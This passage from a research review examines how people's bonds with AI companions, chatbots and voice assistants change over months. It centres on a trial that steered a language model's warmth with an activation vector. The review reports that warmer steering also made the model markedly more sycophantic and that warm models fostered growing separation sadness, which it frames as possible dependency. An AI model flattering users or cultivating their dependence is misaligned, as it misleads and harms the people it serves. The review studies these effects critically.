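Studies of a few weeks can't show whether such bonds last. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who still used them, the number who described their relationship in terms of companionship had risen from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%).

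The kinds of relationship changed much less. The share describing a supportive companion rose from 40.2% to 42.3%, and the share describing a romantic or intimate partner from 3.3% to 3.6%. More than half of the continuing users described several kinds of use at the second survey, so many seem to have added companionship while keeping their other purposes. About half of the people in the first survey had already used the platform for over a year, so any early enthusiasm had passed for them. Those who stayed then moved modestly towards companionship.

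Zhang and colleagues also found that people for whom chatbots were a large part of daily life at the first survey used them more for companionship a year later and told them more personal things, even after accounting for how much they did each at the start. These intense users were also more likely to keep using chatbots, but people who initially used them for companionship were not. This suggests that companionship can grow out of frequent use, including use that began for other reasons, though a lasting trait, such as a liking for fiction, could drive both.

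Frequent use is hard to interpret because companion apps also start conversations. *RealCompanion* (2026) draws on transcripts from ten companion users, covering 430 days in total, with each person's days counted separately. The companion wrote first on 217 of those days, so an apparently loyal daily user may be answering a notification much of the time. However, users rarely just tapped a reply that the app suggested, doing so for only 33 of the 12,795 messages they sent.

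### What users say changed

Users often mention predictability, but they mean different things by it. Croes and Antheunis's participants lost interest when they could guess what Mitsuku would say. For Skjuve's Replika users, however, unexpected events and technical faults held relationships back and sometimes ended them. These accounts are consistent if people want fresh conversation from an agent whose character stays the same. Ruth would be bored by an assistant that made the same remark every day, but she would be unlikely to confide in one that was sometimes kind and sometimes curt.

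Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, studied 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. They interviewed each person for about an hour, then invited them to complete a retrospective diary by picking out important moments from their past chats, such as a first difficult conversation or one that changed how they saw the companion. Twelve people completed the diary, and another shared a full chat log. The chats help people remember what happened, though participants still chose which moments to share.

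The relationships typically began when a person lacked support, was under pressure or wanted to explore a fantasy. They deepened because intimacy with the AI took little effort and was available at any hour. They broke down when continuity failed or the relationship came to feel inadequate. People then often returned to the companion or came to see it differently. Continuity depends on the companion's memory. If it forgets last week's quarrel, it can't apologise, and the user has to explain everything again or pretend the quarrel never happened.

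All four of the relationships that Chen and Hiniker recorded as lasting one to three months had ended, while all four that had lasted a year or more were still going. Relationships that end early never reach a year, so this pattern would appear even if time had no effect on closeness. It therefore doesn't show that these relationships become secure with age.

People's routines can change as well. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, for a few minutes to several hours. Some kept it open while they worked or used it at lunch or before bed. The paper treats this as a sign of attachment, since people like to keep those they are attached to close by, but it could equally be a habit.

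It is unclear whether people must trust an agent before they confide in it. In Skjuve's interviews, trust and disclosure tended to grow together, but some users revealed personal things very early. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 companion users. Their data fit a model in which a sense of relationship came before engagement and disclosure better than one in which it came after. But participants answered everything in one sitting, so the survey can't establish which came first.

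In studies that followed people over time, disclosure played a smaller role than it does in social penetration theory. Among Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI users, people who disclosed more at the first survey were no more likely to use chatbots intensively or for companionship a year later, after the researchers controlled for their other use. People also seem to be frank with an agent from the start. Study Bot's users rated the honesty of what they told it at 5.7 out of 7 after the first conversation, and that rating barely changed over the month, though they went into more depth later.

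### Assistants that become companions, and the reverse

Most of these studies covered companion apps or chatbots built for conversation, which most people don't use. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared 101 heavy users of ChatGPT with 103 of Replika, all of whom had used their chatbot for at least a month and for more than three hours a week. The researchers also interviewed 15 people from each group.

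Of the 15 Replika users interviewed, 14 came mainly for companionship, while 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a tool or assistant. But about a third of the ChatGPT users had also come to confide in it or use it like a counsellor. A 34-year-old man started asking ChatGPT for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic illness, and over time he also turned to it for emotional support. A 23-year-old who felt isolated after moving to a new city said it was like a counsellor.

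For both men, a change in their lives seems to have mattered more than the number of conversations. This gives some support to the idea that people see agents as more human when they want company, although neither man necessarily thought ChatGPT had a mind. An assistant someone already uses every day is easy to turn to in a crisis. Other ChatGPT users deliberately kept their distance because they thought it couldn't return their feelings or feared becoming dependent.

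Movement in the other direction, from companionship to practical use, was at least as common. About half of the Replika users also asked their companion for practical help, such as with writing or language practice, while still using it for companionship. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and the mentor advised her on her relationship with the friend.

Most people in both groups were also still polite, saying "please" and "thank you" even when using the chatbot for a task. They had all used it heavily for at least a month, during which they could have formed the blunter habits that the theory of human-media scripts allows for. But Manoli and colleagues spoke to them only once, so some may have been even more polite at the start.

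Users who felt deep affection for a chatbot differed in what they believed about it. About half of the Replika users thought its humanlike qualities were real, while the rest were unsure or felt strongly attached to something they would not call a person. Manoli and colleagues call this "bounded personhood". One ChatGPT user doubted that it was alive but still hesitated to delete the app, because doing so would feel like killing it. A questionnaire about whether AI has a mind would not measure most of what he felt.

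Replika users still felt much closer to their chatbot than ChatGPT users did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. People choose Replika because they want a relationship, so the difference doesn't show how much of that closeness the app created. It does suggest that people can confide in an assistant without counting it as a friend.

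In Manoli and colleagues' survey, Replika users reported much higher affective trust than ChatGPT users (5.7 compared with 4.0) but almost identical cognitive trust (about 4.5 in both groups). The groups differed in age, education and income, and a single survey can't show how either kind of trust developed. But if feeling close to an agent generally made people more confident in its abilities, one would expect Replika users to report higher cognitive trust.

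## What happens to social responses when a voice assistant has been in the home for months?

People usually download Replika because they want company, whereas they mostly use smart speakers to play music, set timers and switch on lights. Smart speakers are therefore useful for studying social responses when few users set out to form a relationship. Millions of people have also lived with one for years, much longer than the chatbot trials lasted. Until 2025, the voice assistants in these speakers mostly matched each request to one of a fixed set of functions, and many of their jokes and greetings were written in advance. Studies from that period describe a much less capable conversational agent than the ones people can buy now.

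### From friend to thing, and from thing to friend

In *Once a kind friend is now a thing*, Cho, Lee and Lee (2019) followed eight households with their first Amazon Echo, the speaker that runs Alexa, using diaries, surveys and interviews over 12 weeks. As the title suggests, users came to see the speaker less as a friend and more as an object, and the paper describes how such agents "lose their presence at home". The researchers trace people's expectations to the speaker's voice, physical form and fixed location. But they began with the observation that some households use their speakers less over time, and they looked specifically for obstacles to use. The study can show how this change happens, but eight households are too few to show how common it is.

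The reverse can also happen. Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, put Echo speakers in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83, who rarely used computers or phones and had never used a voice assistant. The researchers interviewed them four times over three weeks and used daily automated phone calls to ask how they had used the speaker.

Two of the seven came to see Alexa as less human. A 65-year-old man first compared using it to talking to a companion, but after three weeks he called it "a good object to have". An 83-year-old woman first called it company but later said it was like talking to a program. Two others came to see it as more human. One had found it odd to talk to a machine but later called Alexa an invisible friend. The other had felt silly at first, but by the third week she was wishing Alexa good morning and thanking it.

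Some views also changed from one moment to the next. One woman treated the speaker as an object when it was idle but could think of it as a person when it was answering her. Another said goodnight to friends in the lobby of her building but still liked hearing it from Alexa once she was alone in her pyjamas. If impressions change this quickly, a questionnaire score may depend on whether people picture the speaker talking or idle.

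What people call the speaker is also an unreliable guide to whether they respond to it socially. All seven participants sometimes called Alexa "she" or "her", but one did so in front of a visitor to avoid switching the speaker on by saying its name.

### Four months with a speaker

Wienrich and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants*, followed more people for slightly longer. They gave Alexa or Google speakers to students who didn't own one and collected data from 85 of them, aged 17 to 23. The students kept the speakers for nine months, but the results cover only the first four, from the end of October 2021 to late February 2022. After that, the researchers began asking them to try games and a relaxation program, which would have affected how they used the speakers.

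When asked directly, the students rated the assistant 1.2 out of 7 as a "friend" and 1.6 as a "companion", compared with 6.1 as an "information source". Wienrich and colleagues also measured friendship indirectly, by adapting a questionnaire about human friendship that covered frankness, attachment and loyalty, among other things. They used the answers to sort students into a "friend" group of 40 and a "non-friend" group of 33. Between an early survey and a later one, the friend group's average rose from 2.30 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the other group's barely changed, from 1.65 to 1.53.

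Friendship scores rose for about half of the students, but part of the rise probably comes from how the students were grouped. The researchers appear to have sorted them by their scores in the later survey, so anyone whose score had gone up was more likely to be placed in the friend group. Combining the groups avoids this problem, and the average then rises only slightly, from about 2.0 to 2.2. Even the friend group's final score is on the "disagree" side of the scale. These scores fit the conclusion that some students came to reject the idea of a voice assistant as a friend a little less firmly. Wienrich and colleagues go further and conclude that people see voice assistants as friends far more than they admit.

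The students' sense that another person was in the room weakened slightly, from 2.65 to 2.43. They also came to find the assistant less eerie, but their attachment to it and their ratings of how human it seemed hardly changed. So people can get used to a talking speaker without changing their opinion of how human it is.

The students' commands show their behaviour without relying on questionnaires. In the 48 complete usage logs, the friend group used about 3.9 words per command in both the first four weeks and the last four, while the non-friend group went from 3.3 words to 2.9. Like Ruth with her one-word corrections, the non-friend group was dropping unnecessary words. The friend group also said hello and goodbye to the assistant more often, though the two groups did not differ significantly in commands per day.

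The friend group was lonelier and more wary of closeness with other people. This fits the idea that a desire for company sustains anthropomorphism, but it conflicts with the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, in which loneliness on day 1 predicted nothing. Wienrich and colleagues measured loneliness only once, so they can't show whether it led to warmer feelings about the speaker.

### New owners and long-standing owners

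If trust or closeness kept changing for years, long-time speaker owners should differ from recent buyers. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (Seymour and Van Kleek, 2021) surveyed 500 British owners once and based its main analysis on the 328 who had Alexa. Its trust questions mostly concerned cognitive trust, such as whether Alexa responds consistently and gives information as good as a professional's. Its relationship questions came from a scale for how human relationships develop.

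How long people had owned Alexa was almost unrelated to how much they trusted it (a correlation of -0.01), how developed their relationship with it was (0.06) or how human it seemed (-0.02). Seymour and Van Kleek had expected trust to grow with experience. With 328 people surveyed, the true correlation between ownership length and trust probably lies between about -0.11 and 0.10, so any steady rise or fall in trust is probably small.

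It is less able to rule out a change in the first few weeks, which would barely show up if most owners were already past that stage. It also misses people who became disillusioned and got rid of their speaker, and there could be many of them. Of 36 people in an early adopters' programme who had kept an Echo at home for at least a year, many had started using it less or stopped altogether.

People who felt closer to Alexa trusted it more (0.58). In contrast, Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users felt much safer with their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, but were no more confident in its abilities. One possible reason for the difference is that liking a brand raises both closeness and trust scores. People who trusted Amazon also trusted Alexa more (0.48) and reported a more developed relationship with it (0.50). Some of them may have trusted the company for years before buying the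 speaker, in which case living with Alexa added little to their trust.

A longer study followed 128 parents who had a voice assistant at home, surveying them every six months for two and a half years. Parents who enjoyed the assistant, or would be sad if it were gone, used it more. Few saw it as a friend, and seeing it that way had no significant effect on how often they used it. Some would apparently be sad to lose the assistant even though they saw it as a useful and enjoyable tool. Ruth's unease during the outage could be similar.

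### What people still ask for

In 2018, Frank Bentley and his colleagues published one of the first long records of what people say to their smart speakers. They analysed 65,499 commands from 88 homes with a Google Home, over an average of 110 days each. People experimented with wording, and their commands in some areas grew longer over time, but they rarely explored new topics.

In *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*, Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024) collected a much larger record from 173 Google Assistant users, covering 2021 to 2023. Of nearly 393,000 spoken requests, 63% were to control devices such as lights, play something or adjust the sound. A category that includes "good morning" and requests for jokes made up less than 5%. More than half of all sessions had a single interaction, and only 14% had four or more.

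The mix of requests had hardly changed since Bentley's study. Music and other audio made up about 40% of requests in both studies, and alarms and weather about 6% each. The heaviest users in the later study kept using the assistant at a consistent level throughout the recorded period, while the lightest often went months without speaking to it. For many households, then, use continues as a routine with little conversation.

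Logs of this kind usually record a household rather than a person, so an average across households could hide a child who still chats with the speaker every day. *He Is Just Like Me* (2020), which combined interviews with 18 families and their Google Home logs, found substantial differences between adults and children in long-term use. *The Google family home* identified six common types of use among 370 Dutch parents who had owned a Google speaker for at least six months. Logs can also miss politeness, because a speaker generally records only what follows its wake word, the name that switches it on. Pradhan and colleagues point out that participants may have thanked Alexa without saying its name first.

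### Habituation, disappointment or routine

At least three things could explain why a speaker comes to seem like an appliance. People may get used to its greetings and jokes. They may hope for conversation and be disappointed by what they get. Or they may find a few commands useful and stop doing the things that prompted social responses, without feeling any differently about them. All three would produce fewer greetings by month 4, but they predict different results in other cases.

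| Explanation | Users who are satisfied with the answers | A new voice and new jokes | A much more capable assistant with the same manner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Respond less anyway | Response recovers, then fades again | Little change |
| Disappointment | Little decline | No lasting change | Response recovers and stays up |
| A few commands | Respond less as they stop chatting | Little change unless they start chatting again | Recovers only if they find new uses that involve conversation |

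A break in use would be another good test of habituation. Habituated responses typically recover when the stimulus stops for a while, so a habituated user should find the assistant's jokes a little fresher after a month away, while a disappointed user would have no reason to be more impressed than before.

The main evidence for habituation is how students in Wienrich and colleagues' study rated the assistant for stimulation. The rating fell from 3.52 to 2.06 in the non-friend group but hardly changed in the friend group (4.71 and 4.56). Both groups gave similar numbers of commands, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the friend group used a wider range of functions and may have heard fewer repeated replies. To settle this, researchers would need to count how often each person had heard the same reply and check whether interest fell as that count rose.

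The evidence for disappointment is clearer in individual cases. The two people in Pradhan and colleagues' study who came to see Alexa as less human both complained about its chat feature. The man said it asked him questions but didn't respond to what he said. The woman suspected it told everybody the same thing, and she thought a conversation should be personal. Similarly, when Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of assistants such as Siri in 2016, they found that the users expected much more than the software could do.

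Disappointment works less well as a general explanation. In the survey by Trippas and colleagues, 85% of users were at least slightly satisfied with Google Assistant, though people who had given up on it were unlikely to take part. Wienrich and colleagues reported that the assistant had more trouble understanding the friend group than the non-friend group, the reverse of what we would expect if failures put people off. This is closer to what the effectance account predicts for an erratic machine, but it could also be that longer, chattier commands are harder for the assistant to process.

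Routine best explains the logs. People seem to settle on their uses early and keep to them for years, and commands like "lights off" leave few openings for a social response. The case of the woman who saw Alexa as a person only while it was answering her suggests that the response can survive in someone who rarely has occasion for it. But logs can't show why the routine formed. Someone who tried to chat, got nonsensical replies and settled for timers would leave much the same record as someone who only ever wanted timers. The early logs could help to tell these users apart, because a disappointed user should have a run of failed conversations just before the chatting stops. Researchers could also ask long-standing owners to talk with their speaker for ten minutes. If they are as polite and open as new owners, disuse explains more than habituation does.

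All three probably play a part, and the balance probably differs between people. Routine is probably enough to explain the change in households that mainly wanted music and lights. Disappointment matters more among people who wanted someone to talk to, and their behaviour is also the most likely to change with a better assistant.

### Speakers rebuilt on language models

Amazon announced Alexa+, a generative AI version of Alexa, in February 2025 and began releasing it the following month. BusinessGhana's *First impressions of Alexa+, Amazon's upgraded AI-powered digital assistant* reports Amazon's statement that Alexa+ reached "many millions" of users. Google began replacing the assistant in its speakers with Gemini for Home later that year, and people can also talk aloud to ChatGPT. These systems can hold a conversation over several turns and don't depend on prewritten lines, so the disappointed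 users' main complaints should apply less strongly to them.

The Alexa upgrade could serve as a natural experiment on millions of existing owners, but it changed the assistant's wording and abilities at the same time. If owners suddenly began greeting and chatting with Alexa again, either habituation or disappointment could explain why they had stopped. How long these habits lasted would be more informative. If they faded by month 3, that would suggest owners had enjoyed the new manner and then got used to it, while a lasting change would suggest that poor conversation had been holding them back.

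Early accounts hint that Alexa can serve as both an appliance and a companion. A reviewer for Consumer Reports, who had lived with Alexa+ since October 2025, found it still prone to odd glitches but a much better assistant, especially for controlling a smart home, which people already used speakers for. Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) recounts a *New Yorker* profile of an Ohio mother who confided in Alexa as it became more conversational. Neither account includes measurements from before the upgrade, so they can't show whether the old pattern has changed.

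Research on voice assistants that use language models has so far addressed somewhat different questions. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (2024) describes a year of work with older adults, which included building a voice assistant based on a large language model to help them manage their health. Five people tried it, but the aim was to assess how usable and effective it was, not how their feelings about it developed. In a four-week trial in 2025, some participants talked to ChatGPT by voice, but the trial was only about a quarter as long as the period Wienrich and colleagues covered.

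A real retest would use logs and questionnaires to follow the same households from before the upgrade until at least month 4, and would compare them with households that kept the old assistant. It would also need to include people who stopped using their speaker, since they are missing from much of the earlier evidence.

New products could be harder to compare with older speakers. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's first device will be a mobile smart speaker intended as a "humanlike AI companion that lives in the home". People who buy a speaker for companionship will differ from those who bought an Echo to play music. As with Replika, any closeness the new buyers feel at month 6 may reflect what they wanted from the start.

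## What does a month of daily conversation with a warm, friendly AI do?

In their four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues had everyone talk to the same language model but randomly set how warm it was with each person. Later differences between the groups, including in how close people felt to the model, therefore probably came from how it behaved rather than from what people wanted at the start.

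The friendly versions were what the researchers call *relationship-seeking AI*. Such a model jokes, shows a personality and simulated emotion, claims to have its own experiences, gradually reveals things about itself and signals that it cares about the user. The distant versions avoided all of this.

### Setting warmth with a dial

Researchers can make a chatbot friendlier by instructing it in words, but users can undo that by asking for something else. In simulated conversations, a request such as "act more like a tool" shifted models instructed this way by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. To prevent this, Kirk and colleagues used a *steering vector*, which changes the numbers inside the model.

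A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every fragment of the text has its own long list of numbers, known as activations, and the later layers use these to work out the next word. A steering vector is one fixed list of the same length. The researchers added it to the activations at the 31st layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download:

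new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 they add one full copy, and at −1 they subtract one. If Ruth mentioned the quarrel with her sister, a model at +1 might say that its heart ached for her and recall a falling-out of "its own", while a model at −1 might go straight to a list of ways to settle disputes.

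The researchers used almost 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold reply to the same prompt. They trained the vector to raise the probability of the warm reply relative to the cold one when added, and to have the opposite effect when subtracted. The model's own settings did not change.

A test with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and that its replies remained coherent. Requests to change its style now moved it by less than a quarter of a point. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of settings than the trial used. People with a warmer model were therefore probably also talking to a more agreeable one, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Researchers have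 to vary agreement directly to study it, as in the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

### The people and the conversations

The 2,028 British adults who signed up matched the census on age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The researchers gave each person one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), with about 400 people in each group. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday, for a total of 20 conversations. About 91% of those who started were still taking part on the last day, and dropout was similar at every setting, so the loss of bored users distorts the averages much less here than in most long studies.

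Participants were also randomly assigned a type of conversation and a model with or without memory. Half chose from a menu of personal topics such as health, work and relationships, while the other half debated British policy questions with a model that always argued in favour. For half of the participants, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the rest it started afresh each day.

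A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session. About 87% of them returned around a month later to answer questions about their well-being, their beliefs about AI and whether they might seek companionship from it.

Most of the results compare warm models (+0.5 and +1) with cold ones (−0.5 and −1), which were deliberately colder than the ordinary version. A gap between the groups may therefore mean that warmth drew people in, that coldness put them off, or both.

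### The charm fades

In session 1, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. The warm models' ratings then fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19, so the lead shrank by 0.36 points each session. At that rate, the lead was about 4 points by session 20, 62% smaller than at the start.

Kirk and colleagues call this habituation, which describes only part of the change. The warm models lost about 3 points out of 100 over the month but were still more engaging than the cold models at the end. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap between them came from people growing to like the cold models. That could be mere exposure, or people may have learned to appreciate models that get to the point.

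Twenty sessions aren't enough to tell whether the warm models' lead would have lasted. If both trends had continued in a straight line, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. But novelty effects often fade quickly and then level out, so warm models might equally have kept a small lead permanently.

Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, differed by only 0.2 points between the warm and cold models, which is indistinguishable from zero, and this gap stayed stable over the month. People seem to have tired a little of the friendly manner without changing their minds about how useful the model was. Of the trial's results, these ratings come closest to measuring cognitive trust, although an answer can feel helpful and be wrong.

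Personal conversations became less engaging relative to policy debates, too. In session 1, people who discussed their own lives rated the model 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy did. That advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session, a rate that would make personal conversations about 1.6 points less engaging by session 20. Personal conversations also became less helpful relative to policy debates, and scored 4.3 points lower on helpfulness on average over the month.

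Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. This is surprising, because memory should keep later conversations from repeating earlier ones. A friendly manner may partly explain the result by giving the impression of memory. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a warm model rated it 13 points higher for seeming personalised. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, likewise found that memory did not make people feel closer to a model over five days of conversations about relationships.

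### What rose, what held and what fell

If people had simply been losing interest, the other ratings should have drifted down as well. Some did, but others rose or stayed level.

| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Average lead of warm over cold models | Course over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to about 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week |
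| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 | No significant trend after week 1 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI company in future | 5.8 | Measured before and after |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | 11.0 | Measured at the end |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 | Measured at the end |

Sadness at the end of the week was the trial's main measure of wanting, which Kirk and colleagues also call separation distress. This sadness rose at every setting, but faster with warmer models. Their estimates imply a rise of about 2.5 points a week at +1 and 1.3 at −1.

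Feeling understood, by contrast, fell over the month, and somewhat faster with the warmer models. People with warm models still felt more understood than people with cold ones, but less so than they had in the first week. In a good friendship, the early excitement may fade while the sense of being known grows, so the researchers argue that this was not an ordinary maturing friendship. The decline isn't universal. Suh, Hadley and Saha note in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) that perceived empathy rose in Chandra and colleagues' five-week trial.

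After four weeks, people who had talked with a warm model had a stronger wish for future company than people who had talked with a cold one, even when the researchers adjusted for their earlier answers. Topic mattered slightly more than warmth. People who had talked about their own lives scored 7.5 points higher on this wish than those who had debated policy. They were also more willing to confide in the model and to act on what it said, and both gaps widened during the month while the conversations became less engaging.

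At the end of the trial, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers. They could finish at once or stay to say goodbye to their AI, which took extra time but earned no extra pay. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they had reported more sadness on average than those who left (65.6 compared with 35.9).

The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the model only once. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 44% chance means odds of 0.79. Half of that is about 0.39, or a 28% chance. The difference between 28% and 44% is large, but the share of people who said goodbye was less than twice as high.

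It is hard to say how much attachment a goodbye shows. Many people say goodbye to a machine out of habit, just as they thank it, and more than a quarter apparently did so after a single session. Goodbyes were also fairly common at the coldest setting (−1), where 15.8% of the people who said goodbye felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Participants' beliefs about AI in general changed less than their feelings about their own model. Most still thought AI is not conscious, and on average they placed their model nearer to "tool" than "friend". That view stayed the same after the first week, while their enjoyment, sadness and sense of being understood kept changing.

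A month of daily conversation did not make people measurably healthier or less lonely. Warm models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a conversation, but the boost shrank over the month. After four weeks, people who had used warm and cold models scored the same on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. People who discussed personal matters ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the personal group did no worse than people who had only one session, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that personal conversations took the place of something better rather than doing harm.

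### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages can't show whether the same people came to like the model less and want it more, so the researchers estimated each person's trends in liking and wanting (the weekly sadness). They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

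The largest group came to like and want the model more. Another 18.1% came to like and want it less. A further 13.8% enjoyed it more without becoming sadder about stopping, which the researchers call healthy satiation. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which they describe as a sign of "dependency formation".

They then asked how many of these cases the warmth itself produced. The *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology, is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk:

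number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with warm models − risk with cold models)

The odds that a person's wanting would rise while their liking fell were 1.28 times as high with warm models as with cold ones. That fits risks of roughly 25% and 21%, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. So if 23 people used a warm model for a month instead of a cold one, about one more of them would show this pattern, in addition to the five or so who would have shown it anyway.

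There was one extra case per 11 people among those who discussed personal topics with a warm model, compared with those who debated policy with a cold one. Pairing a warm model with personal topics is closer to how people use companion apps, and the evidence for its effect is stronger.

The figure of 23 is much less certain than it sounds. The researchers tested only whether warmth increased the risk, and got a p-value of 0.025. A test that also allowed for a decrease would give about 0.05, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data fit anything from roughly one extra case per dozen people to almost none.

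The sorting is also coarse because it depends on the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose enjoyment fell by half a point and whose sadness rose by one would count among the 23%. Sadness at stopping, even when it grows, also doesn't show that a person finds it hard to stop. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk summarised by the research organisation FAR.AI, Gausen describes the findings of the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the trial's researchers work, as "addiction-like". That description is stronger than these data support. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots did not find that they amounted to true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

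### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

The effects peaked at +0.5 rather than at the warmest setting, +1. At +0.5, people found the model most engaging, became most attached to it, saw it most as a friend and were most interested in future AI companionship. At +1, people liked the model less and were less attached to it.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A machine can be pleasant and remember to ask about your day without going beyond what people expect of software, but talking about its feelings or its childhood does go beyond that, and some people recoil. Clumsy writing is a less likely explanation, because coherence fell little in the earlier test.

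Pace may also matter. According to social penetration theory, people become close by revealing a little at a time. The model at +1 was intensely friendly from the first conversation, which many people would find off-putting in a new acquaintance too. If so, a model that began at 0 and grew warmer over several weeks might not meet the same resistance, but this trial didn't test that. Alternatively, some people may have loved the warmest model while others couldn't stand it, which would also lower the average.

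This finding distinguishes warmth from most addictive drugs, which tend to create more dependence at larger doses. It is only somewhat reassuring, because ordinary assistants are near the middle of the range of warmth settings. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28. They describe this as closest to the setting with the most impact, 0.5, but it is barely closer to 0.5 than to 0, and the margin of error (0.22 to 0.39) includes values closer to each.

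Agreeableness seems to have a similar limit. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants, if anything, disliked a chatbot made more sycophantic than its ordinary version. They may still have liked the amount of flattery the ordinary version already gave them.

### Does the trial really show wanting without liking?

The main difficulty is that most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model altogether. "Finished this week" meant a weekend's break on the first three Fridays but a permanent end on the fourth. A straight line through four weekly scores will slope upwards even if only the last score rises, so "1.9 points a week" may give a false impression of steady growth. The trial's weekly discussion of whether people wanted to continue taking part may also have kept the ending on their minds.

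This leaves open a less alarming explanation, that novelty inflated the first ratings of the warm models and the prospect of parting inflated the last ratings of sadness. People often feel sad on the last day of a class, even one they had begun to find slightly tedious. The two effects are familiar, and together they could make liking fall and wanting rise without anyone developing a craving.

But this doesn't fully explain the results, because all the groups faced the same ending, yet people with warm models were sadder, by an average of 6 points across all four weeks. They were also more interested in AI companionship in future. So warmth had an effect that lasted after some of its appeal had faded, even if the sadness didn't grow from week to week.

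Sadness is also a doubtful measure of wanting. Wanting in Berridge and Robinson's sense makes a person act, so it would normally show in behaviour, such as opening the app more often or coming back sooner after a break. But the researchers paid people to attend, and the closest thing to a free choice was the goodbye, which people made only once.

Comparing the month-long group with the single-session group gives weaker evidence than comparing warm and cold models, because participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. People willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may be more inclined to say goodbye to one. The two groups also answered some questions at different times. The month-long participants gave their views on AI consciousness right after their last conversation, while the single-session participants gave theirs a month after their only one. Warmth changed these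 views by 4.9 points in the month-long group and by a negligible 0.9 in the single-session group. Repetition may explain the difference, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, but the effect of a single conversation could also have worn off during the month.

Finally, the model was older and far smaller than the leading assistants of 2025. A more capable model might stay interesting for longer, which would slow the decline in liking. It might also make people feel better understood. Either change would weaken the contrast between liking and wanting, but a more capable model could just as well make people sadder to lose it. We don't yet know how large these effects are in current assistants.

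By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have repeated the trial or published a direct reply to it. The closest thing to a check is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, in which Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 981 people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, before and after 28 days of daily ChatGPT use. People could choose both AI and a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

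The change depended on the conversation topic, which the researchers assigned at random. Interest in talking to AI about personal issues rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who had discussed such issues with ChatGPT and by 9.5 points among those free to discuss anything, but it did not rise among those given impersonal topics. This supports the British finding that a month of personal conversation makes people more open to AI company. The study used a different model and, unlike the British study, did not compare volunteers for a short study with volunteers for a long one. But Shi and colleagues did not vary the model's warmth, and like the British researchers they recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to.

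### What first impressions teach a model

Kirk and colleagues conclude that a common way of training AI is likely to make models warmer than people would want after weeks of use. Developers show people two replies, ask which they prefer and adjust the model to produce more replies of the preferred kind. The people judging usually see a brief exchange with a model they have no history with, which is when warmth is most appealing.

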